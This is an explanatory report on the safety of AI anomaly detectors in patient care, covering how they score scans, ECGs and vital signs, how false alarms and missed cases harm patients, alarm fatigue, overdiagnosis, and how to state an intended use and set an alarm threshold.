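# Safety requirements for AI anomaly detection in patient care: false alarms, missed cases and the validation needed before use

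## How a clinical anomaly detector works and what its errors are

A clinical anomaly detector is software that compares a patient's data with a learned model of what is normal and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. The data may be a brain scan, a heart tracing or a night of pulse and oxygen readings. The alarm may be a sound, a pop-up, a mark on an image or a higher place on a radiologist's worklist. It is meant to make a clinician look again, and the clinician still makes the diagnosis.

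A clinical anomaly detector can raise an alarm for a patient who does not have the condition (a false alarm) or fail to raise one for a patient who does (a missed case). Most of the work of bringing a detector into a hospital is finding out how often each error happens, and to whom, before patients depend on it.

### Learning from normal data

In the strict sense, an anomaly detector is a model trained only on normal data. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) uses this definition for images of tissue. With this approach, developers do not have to collect and label examples of every disease, which may be nearly impossible for rare diseases. For example, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, used an archive of 1,089,367 electrocardiograms (ECGs,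 tracings of the heart's electrical activity). One dangerous form of heart block appeared in fewer than 0.002% of them, or about twenty tracings.

Reconstruction is one of two common ways to get from normal training data to an alarm. During training, a neural network repeatedly compresses healthy images into short codes and rebuilds the images from them, until the copies are good. Because the network has been trained only on healthy anatomy, it should rebuild a diseased area badly, ideally replacing it with something healthy-looking. The software subtracts the copy from the original, and the remaining differences mark the suspicious area. Adding up these differences gives the anomaly score, a single number that is higher the further the case is from normal.

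The other way compares a scan with stored data from normal images, without making a copy of the scan. A network turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the software stores the features of many normal images in a bank. For each patch of a new scan, the software finds the nearest stored features and measures the distance to them. A patch far from everything in the bank raises the score. Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*, trained models on 48,286 normal cross-sectional scans of the retina and then scored each model both ways.

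The tool raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals* (2025) includes among its options a simple rule that puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a set of normal tracings. This rule means that about one normal tracing in twenty will set off an alarm. Choosing the threshold is more a clinical question than a technical one, because it sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

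Vital signs allow a version compact enough to write out. Rasmussen, Grønbæk and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying physiological stability in the general ward using continuous vital signs monitoring*, took 491 patients recovering from major abdominal cancer surgery and picked out 161 who had gone home without a serious complication. Their last 24 hours of monitoring served as "normal". Each observation x held four averages: systolic blood pressure, heart rate, blood oxygen and breathing rate. The software places a small bell-shaped hump over every stored normal observation and averages the humps into a density f(x), which is high where stable patients cluster and low elsewhere. The score and the alarm rule are then

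score(x) = −log f(x), with an alarm if score(x) > λ

where λ is the threshold. The software can recompute the score every ten minutes.

Reconstruction works only if the network fails to reproduce signs of disease, and a good network may reproduce them. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 33 brain-scan studies in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, call this the reconstruction paradox. A powerful model may copy a tumour so faithfully that subtracting the copy from the scan leaves nothing to see. Haghighi's group ran into this problem with retinal scans. When they took large ready-made image networks, left them unchanged and trained only a simple output layer, the resulting detectors caught between 7% and 9% of the abnormal scans. The best model caught about 85% after the group retrained the whole network, weighted the training towards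 the retina, and taught the network to separate normal scans from artificially distorted copies.

Making the network weaker does not solve the problem, because it can cause the opposite failure. In *In-Batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in an Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task*, Githinji, Gul and colleagues (2026) describe how an over-constrained model loses fine anatomical detail, reconstructs healthy tissue badly and so produces false alarms. The risk of both missed cases and false alarms is therefore part of the design before anyone chooses a threshold.

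### Detectors for one named condition

Developers train a single-condition detector on labelled examples, such as scans with and without a brain bleed, to tell the two apart. The output is again a score with a threshold, but a high score now means that the scan resembles the bleeds in the training set, not that it differs from normal.

This narrower task is easier to do well. On the standard brain-tumour benchmark, Mahé and colleagues found that no method trained without disease labels approached the accuracy of those trained with them. But a model trained on labelled diagnoses can find only the types of abnormality in its training data, as Huang and colleagues note of ECG software. If a brain-bleed detector raises no alarm for a scan that shows a tumour, its maker will not count that as a missed case, but a tired doctor who takes the absence of an alarm to mean the scan is normal has still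 been misled.

Most tools in hospital use are single-condition detectors. The evidence for this is strong but indirect, because lists of authorised products are easier to find than counts of installed ones. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, and its worked example is a brain-bleed detector. A trade press article, AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, lists among the additions eight image analysers for breast cancer, breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay, and nine products that sort and prioritise scans.

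At least one exception, Visensia, is on the market. It combines five vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood oxygen and breathing rate) into one index. NICE, which assesses health technologies for England's health service, describes the index in its *Technology overview* as based on a "model of normality" drawn from high-risk patients on a general ward. According to *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*, the product has FDA approval and a European CE mark, and its official alarm point is an index of 3 or more. In brain imaging, by contrast, strict anomaly detectors are still research tools. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) tested six of them on more than 2,000 scans and judged the field far from ready for clinical use.

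The two designs can overlap. Huang's group first trained a network to restore blanked-out stretches of ECG without using diagnoses, then fine-tuned it on labelled tracings covering 116 types of abnormality. Someone assessing a product therefore learns more from what data the developers used at each stage than from what the brochure calls it. The training data also matter when interpreting the evidence, since much of what researchers know about effects on patients comes from single-condition detectors and may not apply to other kinds.

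Three kinds of data recur in this field. Scans are the most studied, followed by heart tracings, which suit the strict approach because hospitals hold huge numbers of normal ones. The third kind is the stream of vital signs and laboratory results from wards and intensive care, where "normal" is hardest to define. *Novel architecture for gated recurrent unit autoencoder trained on time series* reports that a reconstruction network for intensive-care records reconstructed sicker patients' data less accurately, as an anomaly detector should. The reason is unclear. Extreme values may have been scarce in the training data, or the network may have reconstructed poorly the jagged traces that appear when staff correct a patient's blood pressure with drugs. In the second case, a high anomaly score would partly reflect the treatment.

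### Why unusual does not mean ill

An anomaly score measures only how far a case is from the training data, and that distance can fail to correspond to disease in many ways.

Age is the most pervasive cause of false alarms. Brains change with age, and Frotscher's group found that every algorithm they tested wrongly marked more tissue as abnormal in older healthy volunteers than in younger ones. The algorithms also made more false marks on healthy men's brains than on healthy women's, and error rates varied with the scans' source and protocol. Old scars can cause false alarms too. In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on 255 brain anomalies from a public collection, including 38 craniotomies (surgical openings in the skull) and 40 changes left by earlier treatment.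 A detector that flags these is working as designed, though the patient may have been well for years.

Implants and scanner faults can also trigger alarms. The same group built a second detector for pelvic scans in prostate radiotherapy and tested it on metal hips, images that cut off part of the body, blurring from movement and "ghosting", where faint copies of the anatomy appear in the wrong place. None of these is an illness, but the detector is meant to flag them because other software uses the scan to plan the radiation. Kadhim and colleagues show an example in which a commercial program converted a scan with a metal hip into a synthetic X-ray-type image that showed soft tissue where there should have been bone. The program's maker excludes hip implants from its intended use. An alarm for a metal hip is therefore correct in a tool that checks image quality, though it would be a false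 alarm in one that looks for tumours.

"Normal" means whatever the developers put into the training set. For the pelvic detector, that was 384 men with prostate cancer, so its normal data include prostate tumours. Normal readings also vary with the time of day. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that a model built on daytime readings classes a healthy sleeping heart rate as abnormal and can miss a rate that is worryingly high for three in the morning. They fitted twelve models, one for each two-hour period of the day.

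Laboratory tests have produced both false alarms and missed cases for decades. The usual reference interval for a blood test excludes 5% of disease-free people, as *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* explains. If a healthy person has twenty unrelated tests, the chance of at least one "abnormal" result is about 64%. A result inside the interval does not rule out illness either, because the patient may have a disease that does not affect that measurement, as *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* notes.

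### Counting the errors

To count errors, investigators need a reference standard, which is the method they use to decide whether a patient truly had the condition, such as a biopsy or the agreed reading of three specialists. Comparing the tool's output with that standard places each patient in one of four groups: true alarms and missed cases among patients with the condition, and false alarms and correctly unflagged patients among those without it. The standard performance measures are calculated from these four counts.

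- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right.
- Prevalence is the share of the tested patients who have the condition.

Sensitivity and specificity look like the important pair, and they are the ones that tend to appear in headlines. For the nurse or doctor answering the alarm, however, the figure that counts is the positive predictive value, and that depends heavily on prevalence:

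positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 1% of 10,000 patients have a condition, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 90 of the 100 patients who have it and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 who don't have it, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, would be correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, the same tool would produce 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones per 10,000 patients, so 50% of its alarms would be correct.

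| Out of 10,000 patients | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 8,910 | 8,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 50% |

Suppose a hospital buys the software on the strength of results from a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the condition, and runs it on every admission, where 1% do. The same software will then produce eleven false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true again, with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%. Unflagged patients are less likely to have the condition at the lower prevalence. Roughly one in 890 has it, compared with one in 82 at 10% prevalence.

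Published test sets often hide this effect because researchers balance them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Electrocardiograms*, trained a strict detector on 346,353 normal tracings and reported a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 83.0%. Half of the test tracings were abnormal. With that mix about 83% of alarms would be right; at 1% prevalence the same two figures give about 5%. (The paper's text defines sensitivity and specificity the wrong way round. The two numbers are so close that it hardly matters here, but it is a good reason to check definitions before comparing products.)

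Nearly every study also reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing models, but a ward cannot use it to predict how many alarms to expect.

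A detector's score also depends on what counts as "sick". Rasmussen's vital-signs detector scored between 0.772 and 0.993 when the target was a high reading on the ward's early warning score, a points system that nurses calculate from much the same vital signs. For serious adverse events, the outcome that patients care about, it scored 0.594 to 0.611, not far above guessing. Visensia did only slightly better in a Japanese high-dependency unit. *Efficacy of Early Warning Scores as the Prediction Tool for Detecting Patients* (Ehara, Masuda and colleagues, 2024) covers 356 admissions and reports an AUROC of 0.647 for Visensia on a combined measure of deterioration, against 0.701 for the ordinary points-based score.

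A high AUROC can also mislead when the target is rare. Mahé and colleagues cite a multiple sclerosis detector with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.886. Its precision (the share of flagged pixels that are right), averaged over all thresholds, was only about 0.2. The lesions fill a tiny part of the brain, so even a low rate of false marks can produce more false marks than true ones, as in the 10,000-patient example.

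### Who does what

The maker trains the model and states which patients, data, users and decisions it is intended for. A regulator such as the FDA decides whether the maker may sell it for that use. The hospital decides whether to install it, tests it on its own patients and monitors it afterwards. An ethics committee reviews research on patients or their records, including whether the investigators must ask for consent. Rasmussen's patients gave consent, and the board overseeing Ehara's study of past records waived the requirement. The clinician responds to the alarm or overrules it. Stanford HAI notes that many hospitals run these systems with limited means of checking their performance, which leaves clinicians to work out which outputs to trust.

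## What false alarms and missed cases do to patients and hospitals

A false alarm causes harm only when someone acts on it, and a missing alarm only when someone relies on its absence. Because the harm depends on what people do next, two hospitals with the same software and error rates can have very different numbers of injured patients.

### From a false alarm to harm

Suppose a detector marks a harmless scar on a chest scan. The radiologist cannot rule out cancer and orders another scan, which exposes the patient to more radiation and perhaps weeks of worry. If the second scan is also inconclusive, the next step may be a needle biopsy, which can cause bleeding or a collapsed lung. These follow-up tests are hard to stop because each decision is reasonable given the one before it.

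Doctors try to treat suspected sepsis quickly, so a false sepsis alarm, such as one from Epic's patient-records software, can lead them to give a patient antibiotics within hours. The antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and gut infections, and can lead to resistant bacteria.

Admitting a patient to hospital as a precaution also carries risks. The medical news site MDedge describes research on adults who came to emergency departments with chest pain but had reassuring vital signs and ECGs, and two negative blood tests for heart damage. Their chance of a cardiac event was 0.06%. Admission exposes such patients to needless tests, hospital infections, blood clots, pneumonia and falls. A false alarm on the ECG could lead a doctor to admit them. False alarms can also cause harm without leading to further treatment. One person told the FDA of a panic attack after a consumer ECG device wrongly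 indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

False alarms can also delay care for other patients. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 1% of whom had the condition, the tool raised 990 false alarms. If a clinician spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 165 hours. When the tool sorts a radiologist's worklist, a false alarm moves a non-urgent scan ahead of others, which then wait longer. A study that follows only flagged patients will miss this harm because it falls on patients the tool didn't flag.

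Before buying a system, a hospital would like to know how much the follow-up to each alarm costs. Manufacturers' public documents seldom help. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), manufacturers gave no safety assessment results for 496 devices (71.8%) and reported potential health risks for only 42 (6.1%). The hospital has to estimate this cost from its own records, by counting the tests, bed-days and complications after each alarm and subtracting those that would have happened anyway.

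### From a missed case to harm

When a detector is added to ordinary care, a missed case may not harm the patient, because the clinician still finds the disease as before. It does harm when the lack of an alarm changes what people do. A radiologist may read a scan with an unflagged brain bleed later than usual because flagged scans are moved ahead of it. The radiologist may also read it less carefully, assuming that a scan without a flag is normal, which is a form of automation bias.

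Consumer devices can falsely reassure people who need emergency care. Reports filed with the FDA between 2015 and 2021 include five people who were having heart attacks when a home ECG device showed them "normal sinus rhythm". The device looks for certain rhythm disorders and cannot detect a heart attack, during which the rhythm may be regular. One of the five, who had a completely blocked artery, put off seeking emergency care because the device "said nothing was wrong". The manufacturer classed these events as user error because it had stated on the label that the device does not detect heart attacks.

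Clinicians can misunderstand what a detection tool is for. The FDA has written to healthcare providers about software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, after finding evidence that some providers did not know what the software was meant to detect.

Another report describes an incorrect result from software that estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The software found no significant problem in a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis gave much lower values, and doctors carried out an emergency procedure to open the artery. The report does not record whether the first result delayed treatment.

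### Alarm fatigue

False alarms can also cause missed cases. Staff who hear many false or unimportant alarms can become slower to respond to later ones, or not respond at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary bedside monitors, where many alarms sound when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It is relevant to AI tools because they add to the alarms that the same nurses and doctors already receive.

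The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the body that accredits US hospitals, describes the death of a 60-year-old man who was in intensive care in the summer of 2010 with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate rose, his blood oxygen fell, and the monitor sounded an alarm. Staff did not come until about an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died after doctors withdrew life support.

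The number of alarms in intensive care makes such lapses easier to understand. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms in five adult units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, and nobody changed the default limit of 130. Sinno, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight Berlin units, excluding alarms for technical faults such as disconnected leads.

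*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) found that nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly as alarms needing no action accumulated. Bonafide and colleagues put cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to come to the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was there, and compared that time with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

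On the wards, the median response was no slower in the group with the most alarms (8.3 minutes) than in the group with the fewest (9.8 minutes), but the slow responses were much slower. Nurses answered three-quarters of the alarms within 17.8 minutes in the low group, but took 57.6 minutes to reach the same share in the high group. These long delays matter most for safety because an hour-long wait is more likely to harm a patient in trouble than a typical one.

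Either alarm fatigue or a heavy workload would explain these results, and the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. A slow response is also not always a mistake. Only 1.0% of the ward's alarms required any action, so a nurse who finishes giving one child medicine before checking another child's monitor may be setting priorities sensibly. Bonafide's group saw too few real emergencies to tell whether nurses were also slow to respond to those.

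Notifying nurses of an alarm may not make them respond faster. Talley, Hooper and colleagues (2011) report in *Cardiopulmonary Monitors and Clinically Significant Events in Critically Ill Children* that their hospital stationed a technician at a central bank of monitors to notify nurses of alarms, but response times did not detectably improve.

The strength of the effect is unknown. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes a lack of evidence on the exact relationship between the number of alarms and fatigue, and *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) found no standard way to measure alarm fatigue. The effects on staff are also uncertain. A 2025 review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, lists burnout, chronic stress and poor sleep among the reported consequences, but one of the studies it covers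 found no significant link with burnout. It would therefore be rash to predict how much slower a ward will become if a new detector adds, say, twenty alarms a day, or to assume that the extra alarms will have no effect.

### Where "80% to 99%" comes from

Articles on this subject often open with the statement that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or unimportant. Fernandes, Miles and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments*, attribute this range to "informed estimates". Chromik's group gives 72% to 99%. The Joint Commission gives 85% to 99% and cites a 2011 magazine issue from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. Talley's article in that issue gives the same range and cites three older publications, including *ALARMED* by Atzema, Schull and colleagues (2006).

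The 99% at the top of the range quoted for whole hospitals probably comes from Atzema's pilot study, which covered stable patients with chest pain in a single emergency department. Few alarms would be expected to signal danger in such a low-risk group.

The original counts support a high false-alarm figure, but they measure different things. In *Crying wolf*, Lawless (1994) asked staff in a children's intensive care unit to log alarms for a week. In Tsien and Fackler (1997), *Poor prognosis for existing monitors in the intensive care unit*, a trained observer watched one bed at a time and the bedside nurse confirmed each judgement. Drew's group had four nurse scientists check six types of heart-rhythm alarm against the stored tracings.

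| Study | Setting | Alarms judged | What counted as unhelpful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless | Children's intensive care | 2,176 | False (68%) or set off by staff handling the patient or equipment (26.5%) | 94.5% |
| Tsien and Fackler | Children's intensive care | 2,942 | False (86%) or true but irrelevant (6%) | 92% |
| Drew and colleagues | Adult intensive care | 12,671 | False heart-rhythm alarms only | 88.8% |
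| Bonafide and colleagues | Children's intensive care | 1,014 | Needed no action | 87.1% |
| Bonafide and colleagues | Children's general ward | 1,431 | Needed no action | 99.0% |

A measured false alarm rate can depend more on how a false alarm is defined than on which hospital is studied. In Bonafide's intensive care sample, 75.6% of alarms correctly reflected the patient's condition, but only 12.9% needed action. The false alarm rate was therefore about a quarter if only inaccurate alarms count as false, and 87% if every alarm that needed no action counts.

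A single patient can also distort the total. One person with unusually weak electrical signals produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms that Drew's group checked. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were false too, so the general finding still holds.

Some measured false alarm rates are well below the usual range. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that 66.3% of 1,216 intensive care alarms were false. The share fell from 79.5% before nurses received training in alarm management to 48.9% afterwards, so it depends partly on how staff use the monitors.

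There is good evidence that most alarms from conventional monitors need no action. However, none of the studies behind it measured an AI detector, and the share of a new tool's alarms that need no action will vary with the prevalence of the condition it detects.

### Deaths and injuries on record

The Joint Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor, according to the Commission's alert. An event could have several causes. In 36 events someone had wrongly switched an alarm off, in 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate, in 25 the alarm could not be heard everywhere it needed to be, and in 21 the settings were wrong.

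These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate, because reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary. According to the alert, they also shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. The proportion of deaths may be high partly because hospitals report deaths more readily than near misses. A separate FDA database held 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, which industry experts also considered an undercount. Newer totals are hard to find, and a 2022 paper by Sinno and colleagues still cited the 98 events and 80 deaths.

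The FDA has more detailed records on AI products. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, injuries and certain malfunctions linked to medical devices to the agency, and anyone else may report voluntarily. Researchers searched these reports for devices that use machine learning and classified 266 events, involving 25 products, reported from January 2015 to October 2021. Harm occurred in 43 events (16%), and another 175 (66%) involved hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

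Problems with acquiring data accounted for 218 of the 266 events (82%). In 203 of these, the machine captured no data, often because of a mechanical failure such as a scanner arm moving by itself or a plate coming loose. The other 15 involved faulty data. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of all the reports. Algorithm errors were the main cause of 25 events.

Problems with how people used the devices were far less common than problems with the devices themselves, but they were more likely to harm a patient. Ten of the 18 use problems caused harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). The risk of harm was 4.2 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7. The use problems included wrong settings, a radiotherapy target moved by an accidental click, and heart attack patients relying on a rhythm detector. The comparison includes only 18 use problems,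 and people are probably more likely to report misuse when it has hurt someone. Still, a hospital that checks only the algorithm would miss most of the problems in these reports.

Later searches found different totals. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% involved fewer than five products, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* counted 489 events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Much of the difference comes from how each search defined an AI device. For example, the researchers who classified the 266 events left out glucose meters because they found no evidence that the meters used machine learning.

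The reports also lack detail. Babic's group found that all 943 lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two were classed as deaths, but the text of both indicated no connection with the device.

Missed cases are probably the least visible AI failures. To report one, someone has to learn that the patient was ill, remember that the software raised no alarm, and connect the two. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to recognise a device's part in an event among the reasons for under-reporting, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting. A low number of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that an AI tool is safe.

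### When a correct alarm does harm

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. When a tool flags such a cancer and a biopsy confirms it, investigators record a true alarm rather than a false one, and the tool's positive predictive value goes up. The patient then has treatment that can only do harm. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because nobody knows what would have happened to each of them without treatment.

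South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer, which involved no AI, is the standard example of overdiagnosis. After the country began a national cancer screening programme in 1999, clinics offered a neck ultrasound as a cheap extra. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, report that the diagnosis rate in 2011 was fifteen times the 1993 rate. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, but deaths from the disease stayed between 300 and 400 a year.

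Deaths should have fallen if the scans had been catching dangerous cancers early, and risen if dangerous cancers had become much more common, unless better treatment cancelled out the increase almost exactly. The size of the tumours is evidence against that coincidence. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park et al., 2016) reports that incidence rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2008, and that tumours smaller than two centimetres made up 94% of the increase.

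Nearly all the patients had surgery. Most people who have the whole thyroid removed take replacement hormone for life. In insurance records covering more than 15,000 operations, 11% of patients developed a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

A detector that picks up smaller and subtler abnormalities could repeat this pattern of overdiagnosis in other organs. Strict anomaly detectors may be especially prone to it because they flag anything unusual, rather than findings chosen because they endanger patients. Sensitivity and specificity don't reveal the problem, since an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. Measuring overdiagnosis requires comparing groups of patients over years, so a higher cancer count from computer-aided mammography does not by itself show that women benefit.

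### Are extra alarms a fair price for fewer deaths?

Many clinicians would accept a great many false alarms to avoid one missed death, with some reason, since even rare alarms can identify patients in real danger. CRTonline's *Time to Get Selective About Cardiac Telemetry Post-PCI?* describes a Mayo Clinic study of patients on heart monitors after receiving a stent. Only 2.2% had an alarm that needed action, but 6.5% of those patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.3% of the others. The monitoring would seem pointless if judged only by the proportion of useful alarms.

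An alarm can correctly identify a dying patient without helping them, so true alarms cannot simply be counted as lives saved. After setting aside one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, Drew's group confirmed 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. Twelve of the episodes, in six patients, lasted 30 seconds or more, and all twelve were life-threatening. Three of the patients had asked not to be resuscitated and died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived to leave hospital. The alarm may well have saved that patient.

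The burden of false alarms also depends on what each one leads to. At 1% prevalence, the example tool raised eleven false alarms for each true one. If one true alarm in fifty prevents a death, there are about 550 false alarms for each death prevented. That is a small burden if staff only have to glance at the patient each time, but a large one if every false alarm leads to a biopsy.

Alarm fatigue further weakens the case for a lower threshold, because extra alarms may reduce the benefit they are meant to provide. Suppose that, among 100 patients with the condition, the tool flags 90 and staff respond promptly to 95% of alarms. About 86 patients get prompt help. If a lower threshold raises the number flagged to 95 but the added false alarms cut prompt responses to 85%, only about 81 patients get prompt help. These response rates are invented, and real ones could favour either threshold. A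 test on stored data cannot show which threshold is better, because it does not measure how staff respond to alarms.

A fair test would randomly assign whole wards to work with or without the tool, or with a higher or lower alarm threshold. Randomising individual patients would hide part of the effect, since the same nurses answer everyone's alarms. Investigators would need to record deaths and time to treatment for all patients on the wards, flagged or not, along with the tests, drugs, complications and bed-days that followed each alarm. They would also need to record response times for every kind of alarm, including those from older monitors, and whether staff already knew about the problem when the tool flagged it.

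## Stating the intended use and setting the alarm threshold

A hospital has to decide what an alarm is for before it can decide when the alarm should sound. That purpose belongs in the intended use, the maker's statement of which patients, data, users and decisions the tool is for. The statement has legal weight, but it is also a design choice. The same software needs a different threshold for a different intended use because the consequences of its errors change.

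### Writing a use that can be tested

"Detects abnormalities on head scans" is a poor statement of intended use because no result could show that the software had failed at it. *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), guidance from the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), advises that a purpose is probably wrong if the maker could not run a trial or assemble clinical evidence to show that the device performs well enough for it.

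The guidance uses a hypothetical product for diabetic eye disease as an example. Its maker first describes it as monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes. But the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, and the description could apply equally to use by a community optometrist or a hospital specialist. The revised description specifies that trained optometrists will use the product with particular scanners to detect the earliest stage of the disease in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. It also includes a claim of at least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity, which an investigator could disprove if it were wrong.

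Makers who keep the intended use vague to preserve their options tend to need more evidence, because the MHRA assumes the widest possible population when a maker doesn't name one and expects evidence for all of it. In another invented case, a company develops gallbladder-cancer software for general practitioners but tests it on scans that specialists took at a single centre. The company has to study general practitioners using the product and narrow the age range, and authorisation is delayed by two years.

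The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) provides a fill-in template covering the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, contraindications, inputs and outputs. The last blank, for how the output fits into the clinical workflow, matters most for the threshold. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, rejects "predicts deterioration" as a purpose because it does not specify what anyone should do differently when the output appears. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, calls for further details: what happens below the threshold as well as above it, how often the test is repeated, and whether the resulting action is reversible.

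For an imaginary head-scan detector, the statement might read:

> The software scores CT head scans of adults in the emergency department, taken without contrast dye on the hospital's two scanners. When a score exceeds the threshold, the software marks the scan and a second radiologist reads it before the patient leaves the department. Otherwise, the first radiologist's report stands. Radiologists read unmarked scans as carefully as they did before the hospital had the software.

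An investigator can check all of this, including the last sentence, by comparing how often radiologists miss findings on unmarked scans with how often they missed similar findings before.

A strict anomaly detector also needs a definition of a correct alarm. A maker could count a flagged surgical scar as a success, while the hospital might count only findings that two specialists agree need treatment or follow-up within 30 days. The MHRA expects a product that combines a sepsis module with a cardiac arrest module to have evidence for both. By the same reasoning, even with that definition, a product claimed to detect "any abnormality" needs evidence for each important kind.

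For monitoring tools, the intended use statement should include how often the software scores a patient. With a 3% false alarm rate per score, a well patient scored every hour for a day would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm if the scores were independent. Consecutive readings resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, though still far above 3%. Published accuracy also depends on how many predictions per patient are evaluated. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a single-condition detector on intensive care records from Berlin. The AUROC was 0.67 when every hourly prediction was evaluated and 0.61 with one prediction per patient at a fixed time before sepsis began.

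### The same error in three jobs

IMDRF notes that there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of a software failure, and suggests assuming the failure happens and working out the harm. The harm differs greatly between three common uses of a scan detector.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a worklist | Other patients' scans wait longer | The scan waits its usual turn, or longer if flagged scans overtake it |
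| Prompting a second look | A clinician's time, plus any tests that follow | Little, unless the first reader has become less careful |
| Ruling patients out | A radiologist reads a normal scan, as happens now | Nobody looks at the scan |

US rules limit the harm that worklist software can do. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, describes software that notifies clinicians about urgent scans but does not remove any from the queue, and standard care remains the default for every case. Software that rules patients out lacks this protection. IMDRF gives the example of a program that searches health records for early signs of diabetes. Clinicians review the patients it flags but never hear about those below the threshold, so they may make no decision about those patients.

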